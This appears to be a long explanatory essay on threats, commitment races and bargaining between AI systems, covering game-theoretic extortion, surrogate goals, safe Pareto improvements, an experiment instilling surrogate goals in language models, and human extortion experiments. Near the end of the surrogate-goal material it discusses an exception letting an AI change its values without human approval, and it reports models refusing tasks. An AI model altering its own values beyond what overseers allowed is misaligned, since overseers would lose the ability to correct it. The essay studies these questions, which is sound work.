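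A threatener could be so simple that anyone who thinks about it can see it will never give way. The essay compares such an agent to a rock with an ultimatum written on it. It argues that real rocks have no power, and that if a more intelligent agent made the rock, others should treat its maker as their opponent. It predicts that intelligent agents will choose their commitments without looking at each other's and will aim for roughly equal shares.

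The essay suggests limiting the damage if the agents guess slightly wrong. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and each commits to taking 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another 0.5 per cent of the pie for every 1 per cent by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. Without the second penalty, an agent could safely demand 70 per cent, since at worst it would be cut back to 49 per cent, as if it had demanded less.

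This works well only if the guesses are close. If each agent demands 60 per cent under the same rule, each ends up with 20 per cent, and if each demands two thirds, neither gets anything. A small disagreement causes only a small loss under this rule, but the rule gives no reason to expect the disagreement to be small.

The essay's author soon had doubts, and on 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough for the opponent to influence it. On 16 April, the author described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could commit to refusing rocks but make an exception for any opponent that turned itself into a rock before realising that the agent would make this exception. The exception avoids some clashes, and it doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become a rock, because it covers only opponents that it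 did not influence. But if agents make such exceptions, becoming a rock early and without much thought may be the winning strategy after all.

A reader of the essay argued that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If agents exploit others' willingness to yield to rocks, the others will start to suspect every rock they meet and stop yielding. The author conceded that this might better explain why races end fairly, but it requires simple agents to respond somehow to the refusals of more complex ones. In a 2026 comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a reader repeated the pie example from "an old post of mine" but no longer believed the post's other claims.

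### Do defences against bullying end the race?

Some researchers who take commitment races seriously are still fairly optimistic, because not everyone chooses purely by consequences. Committing to extortion is very attractive to an agent that expects to meet only cowards, but much less so if many potential targets would rather fight than submit. With the numbers in the table above, a threatener that expects more than two thirds of its targets to be firm does better to stay flexible. A bully may even provoke others into joining forces against it.

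People already have defences of this kind, such as pride and a sense of fairness, and AI systems may pick some of them up from human culture. A designer could also add one by giving a system a way to recognise when someone is exploiting it and a rule against going along with it. A cautious system might put off thinking about what hostile agents could commit to until it had learned more about bargaining in general. If enough agents did this before they learned much about each other, the race might never start.

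But a threatener may adopt the same kind of rule. It may reason that anyone who compromises will lose bargaining power, and so bind itself never to compromise. The target's defence still keeps the threatener from profiting, but the target loses 10. A threatener that commits without looking at its targets also relies on its prior beliefs about them. If it believes that only one target in ten is firm, it will commit even if nine in ten are.

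Fair demands have an advantage because a wider range of agents will accept them. DiGiovanni thinks this makes very aggressive demands unlikely to be the norm, and suggests that evolution tends to favour a liking for fairness. But some AI systems might have unusual aims and little to lose from a fight.

Targets may also be able to cooperate by sharing information and agreeing to refuse, so that each one's refusal helps protect the others. As with the citizens facing an unfair government, more than four in five targets would have to refuse before the threats became unprofitable. Threateners who correctly predicted such widespread refusal would make no threats. The agreement would do little against a threatener that had committed to ignoring refusals before learning of it, and threateners could form their own alliance to make sure they all carry out their threats.

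Very intelligent agents may find a better solution than anyone has thought of so far, but the problem also gets harder as the agents become more capable. A stronger Go program is more likely to beat a person but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable agents may find better methods of reaching agreement, but also better ways to get a larger share.

DiGiovanni discusses a method that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, then lists outcomes that get steadily worse for itself and slightly worse for the other agent. If its fair outcome gives each side 100, the next might give it 98 and the other agent 99, and the one after that 96 and 98. Two agents whose ideas of fairness are not too different should reach a compromise, and neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

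DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to take part in the procedure. He imagines an AI system called Clippy that doesn't much mind conflict and is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down. If Clippy took part, Friendly would no longer have to fear a damaging fight and might demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part, but to make the promise credible, it would have to show what it would have demanded otherwise, which may be harder to verify than an ordinary commitment.

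### Bargaining without an equilibrium

Economic models of bargaining often assume an equilibrium, in which each player correctly anticipates the other's strategy. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) builds on Schelling's work with a model in which players can back down from their demands, but only at a loss. In equilibrium, they either agree immediately or make incompatible demands and later back down at a loss. This is more hopeful than a commitment race, but an AI system that has bound itself completely cannot back down, and it may have bound itself without knowing what its opponent would do.

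*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) drops the assumption of equilibrium. Two agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Before they bargain, each chooses a program that determines its demand and what it does if the talks fail. Bargaining starts once each knows exactly which program the other has committed to. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each does what its program specifies, which may mean fighting.

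The programs can be conditional. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half. She also doesn't have to choose the whole program at once. She can make a partial commitment, such as handing later decisions to a successor with a particular decision theory, and leave the details until she knows more.

Each agent also controls what it learns. Suppose Alice plans to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is committed to it. Bob might meanwhile commit to a high demand, hoping that she will hear of it and adapt. She can remove his reason for doing so by closing the channel through which she would hear of it and letting him see that she has closed it. The danger is that he may do the same, so that each commits without knowing what the other has done.

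For simplicity, the model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information. It covers only two agents at a time, so it doesn't include reputation. Conflict can still occur under these assumptions. In a sequel, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni considers three ways Bob might try to prevent it.

Bob could read Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. But Alice can write her program so that it demands more if he has looked, because an agent that looks first is probably willing to adapt. Suppose her program demands 70 per cent of the resource if Bob looks, and that he gets nothing if their demands are incompatible. If he looks, he is sure of 30 per cent. If he demands half without looking, he gets half whenever Alice's demand is compatible with his. He therefore expects to get more by not looking if he thinks the chance of compatible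 demands is above 60 per cent.

Bob could instead choose blindly, but write a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands conflict. Alice then has a reason to write a program that demands more from such programs. Both agents might also follow the same decision theory and expect to reach the same fair demand. But agents with the same theory can still understand the problem differently, have different evidence, or use different shortcuts in their calculations, so one agent's choice may be weak evidence of the other's.

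DiGiovanni doubts that we can rely here on the theorems about repeated play that suggest rational agents would learn to predict each other well enough to reach an equilibrium. An agent's past behaviour may come from encounters with much lower stakes, and its beliefs may have changed since. Rational agents may also fall into several groups that reason differently, so that each agent can accurately predict only others in its own group. And an agent has a reason to avoid information that would correct its beliefs, because it could end up in an equilibrium that is worse for it.

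DiGiovanni therefore recommends asking what each agent is likely to believe about the other, and which action looks best given those beliefs. He warns against explaining behaviour just by saying that an agent wants to "move first" or avoid exploitation. Bob avoids learning Alice's demands because he expects her to ask for more if he adapts to them. He may have no such reason to ignore an offer to make conflict less harmful if it occurs. Someone who took phrases like "move first" too literally might miss this difference and conclude that Bob should ignore every offer from Alice, since responding to one would mean moving second. DiGiovanni adds in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that agents could still lose the chance to accept offers to make conflict less harmful if they make incompatible commitments too early.

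## What else can a target do besides refusing every threat?

A target that refuses every threat still loses 10 in the running example whenever a threatener mispredicts it or has committed to ignoring refusals. A target can limit this loss by sometimes giving in, but too rarely for threats to be profitable. It can also try to reduce the harm done when threateners carry out their threats.

### Giving in some of the time

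Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the Ultimatum Game to explain a rule for sometimes accepting unfair offers. Suppose the players are dividing $10 and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If it rejects every lower offer, proposers have no reason to make one, but the responder gets nothing whenever somebody does. Under Yudkowsky's rule, it accepts $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer would keep $6, so it gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average and would have done better to offer $5. An offer of $1 would leave the proposer with $9, so the responder accepts it with a probability slightly below 5/9.

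| Offer | Proposer would keep | Chance of acceptance is just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

A simpler rule would be to accept $4 with a 40 per cent chance, $1 with a 10 per cent chance, and so on. Proposers would still do best by offering half, but the responder would also reject half of all fair offers. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts as often as it can without rewarding unfair offers. A proposer who offers $4 after honestly misjudging what is fair expects to earn only slightly less than if it had offered $5, so the rule isn't retaliation. The expected loss grows slightly as offers get worse, which gives proposers a reason to stay close to the fair split.

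The same reasoning applies whenever one side makes a demand and the target would prefer another outcome, such as a fair split or no threat at all. Suppose that, compared with that outcome, the side making the demand gains *g* if the target gives in and loses *c* if the target refuses. By the formula from the first section, the demand is unprofitable if the probability of the target giving in is below *c*/(*g* + *c*).

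In one version of Chicken, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 2 on average. Compared with the coin toss, a driver who commits to going straight gets 3 points more if the other swerves and 102 points less if they crash. The other driver can therefore swerve with any probability below 102/105, or about 97 per cent, and the commitment will still be worse on average than the coin toss.

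In the running example, the target can comply just under one fifth of the time. It then loses an average of about 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8 when threatened, compared with 10 if it always refuses. The table also includes Mechanical Blackmail and Alice's threat to destroy Bob's money, both from earlier sections.

| Case | Target can give in just under | Average loss when threatened | Loss if it always refuses |
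|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 97% of the time | 4 | 100 |
| Running example | 20% | 8.8 | 10 |
| Alice and Bob | 33% | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | 99.9% | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |

The benefit varies so much because it depends on how badly a refusal hurts the side making the demand. A crash is a disaster for both drivers, so even a 3 per cent chance of one is enough to discourage a driver from insisting. The threatener in the running example risks only 1 point to gain 4, so it takes at least an 80 per cent chance of refusal to discourage it. Threateners can exploit this by choosing threats that do them little harm to carry out. For example, if the threatener punishes only half of all refusals, the target can comply at most one time in nine without making the threat profitable, and its average loss falls only from 5 to about 4.9.

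When giving in at random helps, it can make resistance worthwhile even if many more threateners are unresponsive. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing every time is better than always paying only if fewer than 0.1 per cent of potential blackmailers are unresponsive. A target that gives in at random loses about $2,000 to each unresponsive blackmailer and nothing to responsive ones, so it does better than one that always pays as long as fewer than about half are unresponsive. In the running example, the limit rises only from 40 per cent to about 45 per cent. These figures assume that responsive threateners can predict the probability that the target will give in, but not the result of each random choice.

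### Unknown payoffs and repeated offers

To use the rule, a target has to know how much the threatener would gain or lose. Suppose the target in the running example wrongly believes that the threatener would lose 4 points, rather than 1, by punishing a refusal. The target will comply almost half the time, and the threatener will gain an average of about 1.5 points per threat. Threateners therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose by carrying out a threat. Advocates of the rule recommend always refusing if the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. A target with partial information can choose a probability of complying that is low enough to make the threat unprofitable under any plausible payoffs.

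If a target complies almost one fifth of the time, the threatener roughly breaks even, whereas it would lose 1 point against a target certain to refuse. A small additional reason to make the threat, such as wanting to impress other targets, could then be enough to make it worthwhile. If the target complied one time in ten, the threatener would lose half a point per threat on average, but the target's own average loss would rise to 9.4.

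Repeated offers create another problem if the responder in the Ultimatum Game judges each one separately. A proposer can offer $1, then $2 if the responder refuses, and so on up to $5. Each offer below $5 has a good chance of success, and the proposer gets about $8.33 on average. A threatener can similarly repeat its demand. If the target makes a new random choice each time, three demands raise the chance that it gives in from 20 to 49 per cent.

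The target can avoid this by making one random choice and sticking to it. In the Ultimatum Game, the responder would have to either treat its first refusal as final or refuse every opening offer and apply the rule only to the last one. If it rejected only unfair offers after its first refusal, a proposer could open with $1, offer $5 if the responder refuses, and earn about $7.22 on average. But people sometimes improve an offer for good reasons. A buyer may walk away, discover that the alternatives are worse than expected, and return with a better price. Nobody seems to have found a version of the rule that allows for this and can't be exploited.

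### Different ideas of fairness

The rule can keep small disagreements about fairness from causing much damage. In the earlier dispute over 90 computers, system A thought its own fair share was 60, while system B thought A should get 45. If A demands 60, B can accept with a probability just under 45/60, so they reach a deal about three quarters of the time. If both insisted on their own view, they would never reach a deal.

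Larger disagreements do more damage. A proposer who sincerely believes that its fair share is $9 of the $10 will be refused almost 45 per cent of the time. Real disputes can involve many issues at once, and one critic of the rule suspects that ideas of fairness might then differ so much that following the rule would be nearly as bad as never giving in. In Yudkowsky's story, children who play the game repeatedly learn to agree on what is fair, so they reject fewer offers over time. But an agent that lowers its idea of its fair share whenever others reject its offers gives them a reason to reject more. Some advocates therefore say that an agent should not do this with strangers whose aims are very different from its own.

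DiGiovanni's more basic objection, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, is that the rule protects a target only if the threatener adapts to it. A threatener may commit itself without finding out what this target would do, which is also a problem for a policy of refusing every threat. In the running example, the threatener then makes almost nothing on average and the target loses 8.8.

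This would matter less if nearly all capable agents adopted the same rule and the same idea of fairness, but DiGiovanni doubts they will. Agents may have to bargain over very high stakes before they are capable enough to find the best method, and the best method depends on whom they expect to meet. Agents that have learned from different opponents may therefore settle on different methods.

Under Yudkowsky's step-down method, described in the previous section, agents who disagree about fairness settle for a slightly worse deal instead of risking a fight. But an agent may opt out of the method if it expects its opponent to demand more once the opponent no longer fears a fight. Other ways of making conflict less harmful have the same problem.

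### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that draws threats away from what someone really cares about. Tobias Baumann proposed the idea in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. A competitor, Alice, tells the agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses, Alice may waste her money and Bob may lose customers.

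Suppose Bob has already made his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on hostile adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she still loses $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

In the running example, suppose the target complies with half of all threats. It loses an average of 7 points per threat, and the threatener gains 1.5. With a surrogate goal, the target still acts as if refusing would lose it 10 points, so it complies just as often. But if the target refuses, the threatener now does something harmless to the target's owner, which still lowers the threatener's own payoff by 1. The owner loses only the 4 points from each payment, an average of 2 per threat, while the threatener still gains 1.5.

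With the surrogate goal, Bob's agent gives in as often as before, so the goal doesn't protect him from extortion. He gains nothing if the agent would always have given in, but if it would always have refused, he avoids all the harm refusing would have brought. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely Alice is to threaten him or how much she could get, as he would if he wanted to pay her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

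The agent has to treat the two threats the same way. If it cared less about burned money, Alice would gain more by threatening the adverts. If it cared more, she could extract more from it than before. When it cares equally, she has no reason to prefer either threat, so she might still choose the harmful one. Bob could give her a reason to threaten burned money by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats about adverts, but this would change how it responds to people who have never heard of its surrogate goal. He could also choose a surrogate threat that is slightly easier for Alice to carry out.

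### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a change to a game "safe" if everyone is certain to do at least as well as they would have in the original game, however that game would have turned out.

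Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is a dispute between two countries over a desert that contains oil. Each country appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain from demanding it. By default, the representatives will also raise armies, because having an army is better for a country whatever the other does. If both then demand the desert, they go to war. The countries could instead tell their representatives not to raise armies, but to act as if conflicting demands were as bad as war. The payoffs are as follows, with the first country's listed first.

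| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies | What the representatives are told to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choices and the same payoffs as in the game with armies, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, nothing changes. The countries don't have to know how likely war was, or agree on who should get the desert.

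This argument assumes that the representatives never choose an action if another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's, because if one country gave up its army unconditionally, the other could invade. Programs that read each other can solve this problem, for example by playing the new game if the other program is identical and sending an army otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is an equilibrium if each country could expect at least its minimax payoff by default.

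An ordinary compromise is harder to reach than a safe Pareto improvement, which appeals to both players whatever they expect. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that two players in Chicken may each expect the other to swerve. Neither will then want to toss a coin instead, because each thinks it would do better by playing the game. Even a player who expected to lose might claim otherwise to get a better deal.

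This also explains why the threatener need not object to the target's surrogate goal. The surrogate goal leaves the threatener's prospects unchanged, whereas a successful refusal policy takes away the 4 points the threatener hoped to gain and so gives it a reason to resist by committing first. Oesterheld and Conitzer give special attention to improvements that require only one player to change its instructions. If that player made commitments just to get more for itself, others might retaliate, much as people reject low offers in the Ultimatum Game. An agent benefits from a reputation for accepting changes that are safe for everyone, though it may also benefit from a reputation for resisting coercion.

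### Renegotiation, payments and outside bets

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs safe Pareto improvements differently, using programs that renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand. If the demands conflict, the programs look for an outcome that is better for both than the fight that would otherwise follow. For example, two AI systems might negotiate over a successor's values, one demanding half the influence and the other 80 per cent. By default, one would respond to the conflict by setting off a doomsday device. If both renegotiate, they still fight for control, but without the device.

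Sauerberg and Oesterheld study what players can achieve if they can also make payments. In one example, two players face a game of Chicken in which a crash gives each of them −9 and every other outcome gives them 6 points in total. Before playing, they agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and then carry out an outcome worth 6 in total, whatever they wrote. Payments then leave each player with what the written choices would have earned in the real game. If both write "dare", they must end up with −18 in total, but the outcome they carry out gives them 6, so 24 points are left over. If the players kept these points, daring would be less risky and they would play differently, so they sell the right to any leftover points to an outsider beforehand. If the outsider expects each player to write "dare" one time in six, this right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point, and the players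 share the price.

This is like insurance in reverse, since the players receive money first and pay out if things go badly. The outsider takes an ordinary gamble, while the players are certain to be better off. The players must not let the price influence their choices, so they could keep it hidden until they finish playing.

To see how often such methods would help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments greatly increased both the number of games with a safe Pareto improvement and the average gain. But payments can also shift gains from one player to the other, which tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, so they may have to bargain over that choice too.

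### Surrogate goals in language models

Can developers give a real AI system a surrogate goal? Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to make language models respond to threats of burning money as they would respond to ordinary threats. They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt:** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches the model to respond to a surrogate threat as it originally responded to the matching ordinary threat.
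- **Three steps:** The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites it as an ordinary threat in a separate conversation, and then responds to the rewritten version in a third.
- **Three steps with trained translation:** This works in the same way, but the researchers first train the model to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations are useful because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. In the third step, the model receives only what appears to be an ordinary threat.

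The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. The model could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled its answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how likely it was to give in. They had to write the basic instructions carefully, because some models tended never to give in to threats and others gave in even to pointless ones.

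The main measure was the squared difference, averaged over scenarios, between how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change and how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterward. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning did best, with the three-step method close behind, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step result for GPT-3.5 is less reliable, because that model often refused to rewrite threats and gave usable answers in only 55 scenarios.

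Oesterheld and colleagues also looked for side effects. Fine-tuning and the three-step method hardly changed how models responded to ordinary threats, but the simple prompt changed their responses considerably. Neither of the better methods generally made models more willing to give in to irrelevant threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The simple prompt's effect on such threats varied by model.

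The methods differed most clearly in 1,216 scenarios in which someone might burn money for reasons unrelated to a threat. An agent with a surrogate goal should not, for example, start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 per cent, and the simple prompt changed it by slightly over 5 per cent when models could reason before answering and over 10 per cent when they couldn't. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on these tests, mostly because the model refused to answer more often.

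The results favour the three-step method, since it was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and had fewer side effects. But the researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, and the other models they discuss are also several generations old. Newer models might follow a simple prompt better, or be more likely to notice that a surrogate threat is harmless.

Also, nobody in the experiment chose which threat to make, so it can't show whether threateners would switch to harmless threats. Real situations may not offer such closely matched threats. A business owner could respond to hostile adverts with adverts of their own, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A threat may also affect a third party whom the surrogate threat would not affect.

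### Would both sides agree to safer conflict?

Alice will switch to burning money only if she believes that Bob's agent cares whether money is burned. This may be hard to prove, because Bob would like the agent to ignore harmless threats. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on commitments others can check afterwards. But an agent's answer to a single surrogate threat may reveal little about how it would have answered an ordinary one. If it refuses to pay when Alice threatens to burn money, she may not know whether it would also have refused if she had threatened to run the adverts.

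In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, published an agenda of open questions about safe Pareto improvements. One concern is that agents will make bolder demands if they expect conflict to be less harmful, much as people with insurance may take more risks. In the earlier contest between firm and flexible agents, the target did better by being firm only if it thought the chance that the threatener was firm was less than one in four. If a clash no longer harmed the target, it would always do better by being firm. A threatener that foresaw this would have no reason to switch to harmless threats.

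Each side will therefore want assurance that taking part won't lead the other to demand more. The agenda suggests two tests. An agent could make the same demands whether or not the other takes part, or the demands it would have made if it hadn't expected the other to take part. The renegotiating programs above could pass the first test by demanding 50 and 80 per cent even from programs that don't renegotiate. The second test is harder, because an agent might have raised its demand long before the negotiation in the hope that the other side would renegotiate.

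The order of decisions may matter for the same reason. If Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal first and then lets it decide how firmly to bargain, the agent will treat burned money as a real loss and bargain cautiously. If Bob fixes its bargaining policy first, knowing that he will add the surrogate goal later, he can choose a very firm policy because he will not suffer the consequences. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

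The 2024 paper on renegotiation gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. Under those conditions, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demands. In the running example, this guarantee would limit the target's loss to 4 instead of 10. But the result depends on assumptions about what the agents believe about each other and whether each can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. The agenda also includes the question of whether the result would still hold if one agent committed before the other.

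The original argument for safe Pareto improvements also has a gap. It shows that a change is better for everyone than the default, but not that each agent should choose it over every other alternative. For example, Bob may prefer a surrogate goal to having none, but might do better still with an agent that refuses all threats. Closing this gap would require an improvement that works for any policy the agents might have chosen, which the renegotiating programs are meant to provide.

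The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers could rule these out by mistake. Suppose, for example, that developers strictly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone, though developers would have to be sure that the system could not use the exception to change its other values.

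## How do people and AI systems respond to threats in experiments?

The case for refusing threats assumes that a target can do more than adapt to the threatener's behavior, and that threateners notice a refusal and care about it. Most laboratory tests of these assumptions use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player can extort another without announcing a threat.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

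Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, gave each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An extorter needs to remember only the last round. Her strategy is a set of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of that round. Her opponent gains nothing by remembering more than she does.

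Both players can get 1 by always defecting. Suppose the extorter wants her average gain above 1 to be three times her opponent's. After each round, she subtracts three times his gain above 1 from her own. Her chance of cooperating in the next round is 1/26 of the result, plus 1 if she has just cooperated.

| Last round | Her gain over 1 | His gain over 1 | Hers minus three times his | Her chance of cooperating next |
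|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only he cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so over a long game its changes average zero. Each expected change is 1/26 of the number in the fourth column, so those numbers must also average zero. Her average gain over 1 is therefore three times his, whatever he does.

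He can still affect how much they both get. If he always defects, each gets 1. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in about 64 per cent of rounds and gets 3.73, while he gets 1.91. An opponent who only tries to raise his own score will therefore tend towards full cooperation, and each point he gains brings her three. Press and Dyson simulated opponents who improved their play in small steps against an extorter whose gain was five times theirs. All of them ended up giving her her highest possible score, although Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

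An opponent who realises that the extorter chose her strategy, and might change it, is in an Ultimatum Game. He can accept his small share, or defect in the hope of better terms. Defecting loses him 0.91 per round and her 2.73. Refusal is less efficient in the running example, where the target gives up 6 to deprive the threatener of 5. But refusing the extorter helps the opponent only if she changes her strategy in response. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, he would do better to accept his small share.

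### Shaping what an opponent learns

A player can also fix her opponent's average score. Suppose she cooperates 80 per cent of the time after both cooperated, 40 per cent after only one did, and 20 per cent after neither did. Her opponent averages 2 points per round whatever he does. With other probabilities, she can hold him to any average from 1 to 3. Press and Dyson suggested that she could slowly switch between such strategies to reward some pattern in his play, and so guide what he learns.

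In machine learning, opponent shaping means training an agent to influence how other agents learn. Many learning agents are vulnerable to this. As Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, an agent that learns independently adjusts only its own behaviour to improve its own results, even though the other agents are changing too. Because such an agent merely adapts to the others, a shaper could teach it to give in to threats. If both agents try to shape each other, each gains by being the one that doesn't adapt, as in a commitment race.

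### People against extorting programs

People don't always adapt as an extorter would like. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The payoffs had the same proportions as above, with €0.30 each for mutual cooperation. The researchers did not tell the students how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

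Two of the four programs were extorters, and the stronger one took three times the student's gain. The other two were generous. They always cooperated after mutual cooperation, sometimes cooperated after the student defected, and were not designed to earn more than the student. A student would have earned the most against any of the four by cooperating in every round.

| Program | Program's average per round | Student's average per round |
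|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.192 | €0.128 |
| Mild extortion | €0.208 | €0.165 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 | €0.260 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 | €0.280 |

Each extorter earned more than the students it played, as the theory predicts, but less than either generous program. Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extorters, compared with 68 per cent against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extorter never cooperated. If the students had always cooperated, the strong extorter would have earned about €0.373 per round, nearly twice what it got, and the students would have earned €0.191.

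The experiment tests the assumption that an extorter's targets merely adapt, but many of these students resisted. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less against the strong extorter lost about 1.1 cents per round and made the program lose 2.9 cents. More than half of all the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Resisting gained the students nothing here, because the programs never changed. But an extorter who could foresee this resistance would have earned more by being generous.

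The students may have had too little time to learn what paid best. Hilbe and colleagues doubted this, because the generous programs were just as complicated and the students learned to cooperate with them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They had 256 students play either 60 or 500 rounds against the strong extorter or the strongly generous program, and told half of them that they were playing a computer.

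When students didn't know they were playing a computer, the generous program earned more than the extortionate one, and its lead was larger over 500 rounds than over 60. When they did know, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 the extortionate program earned more, averaging 2.94 points per round to the generous program's 2.26. In those longer games, the students who knew cooperated with the extortionate program in 56 per cent of the first hundred rounds and 76 per cent of the last hundred.

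More time was therefore not enough by itself to make people give in. Their beliefs about the extorter also mattered, which fits the theory that refusing makes sense only against someone who might respond to the refusal. But people may also care less about whether a machine treats them fairly. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't separate these explanations, because it told students that their opponent was a computer but did not test the effect of telling them that its strategy was fixed. Under either explanation, people might give in more readily to extortion by an AI system they know is a machine than to extortion by a person.

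Human extorters can also be stubborn. Becks and Milinski, in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had volunteers play each other and sometimes paid a bonus to whoever finished ahead. Without the bonus, players used generous strategies. With it, extorters ignored their partners' resistance, and the partners gave in. The resistance still reduced the extorters' gains enough that extortion was worthwhile only because of the bonus. This suggests that threateners may not respond to refusal if they have an outside reason to win.

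Unequal power has a similar effect. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) report in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* that extorters quickly exploited the other players and did much better than non-extorters under the same conditions. Players with equal power in a two-person game may therefore be unusually able to resist extortion.

The stakes in these games were also small. In the 2014 experiment, students earned an average of about €18 to €27, depending on the program, including €10 for turning up. It is much easier to give up a cent to punish unfairness than to refuse a threat when a life is at stake.

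### Does refusing ransoms prevent kidnappings?

In 1973, terrorists in Sudan took several diplomats hostage and made demands of the United States. President Nixon said publicly that the government would not give in to blackmail. According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), the terrorists heard reports of his remarks and within hours killed two Americans and a Belgian. Refusing concessions has been American policy ever since, on the theory that concessions encourage more kidnappings.

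Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found statistical support for this theory. They divided countries into three groups by how often each country made concessions, and used a model that allows the rate of kidnappings to change over time. From 2001 to 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 per cent.

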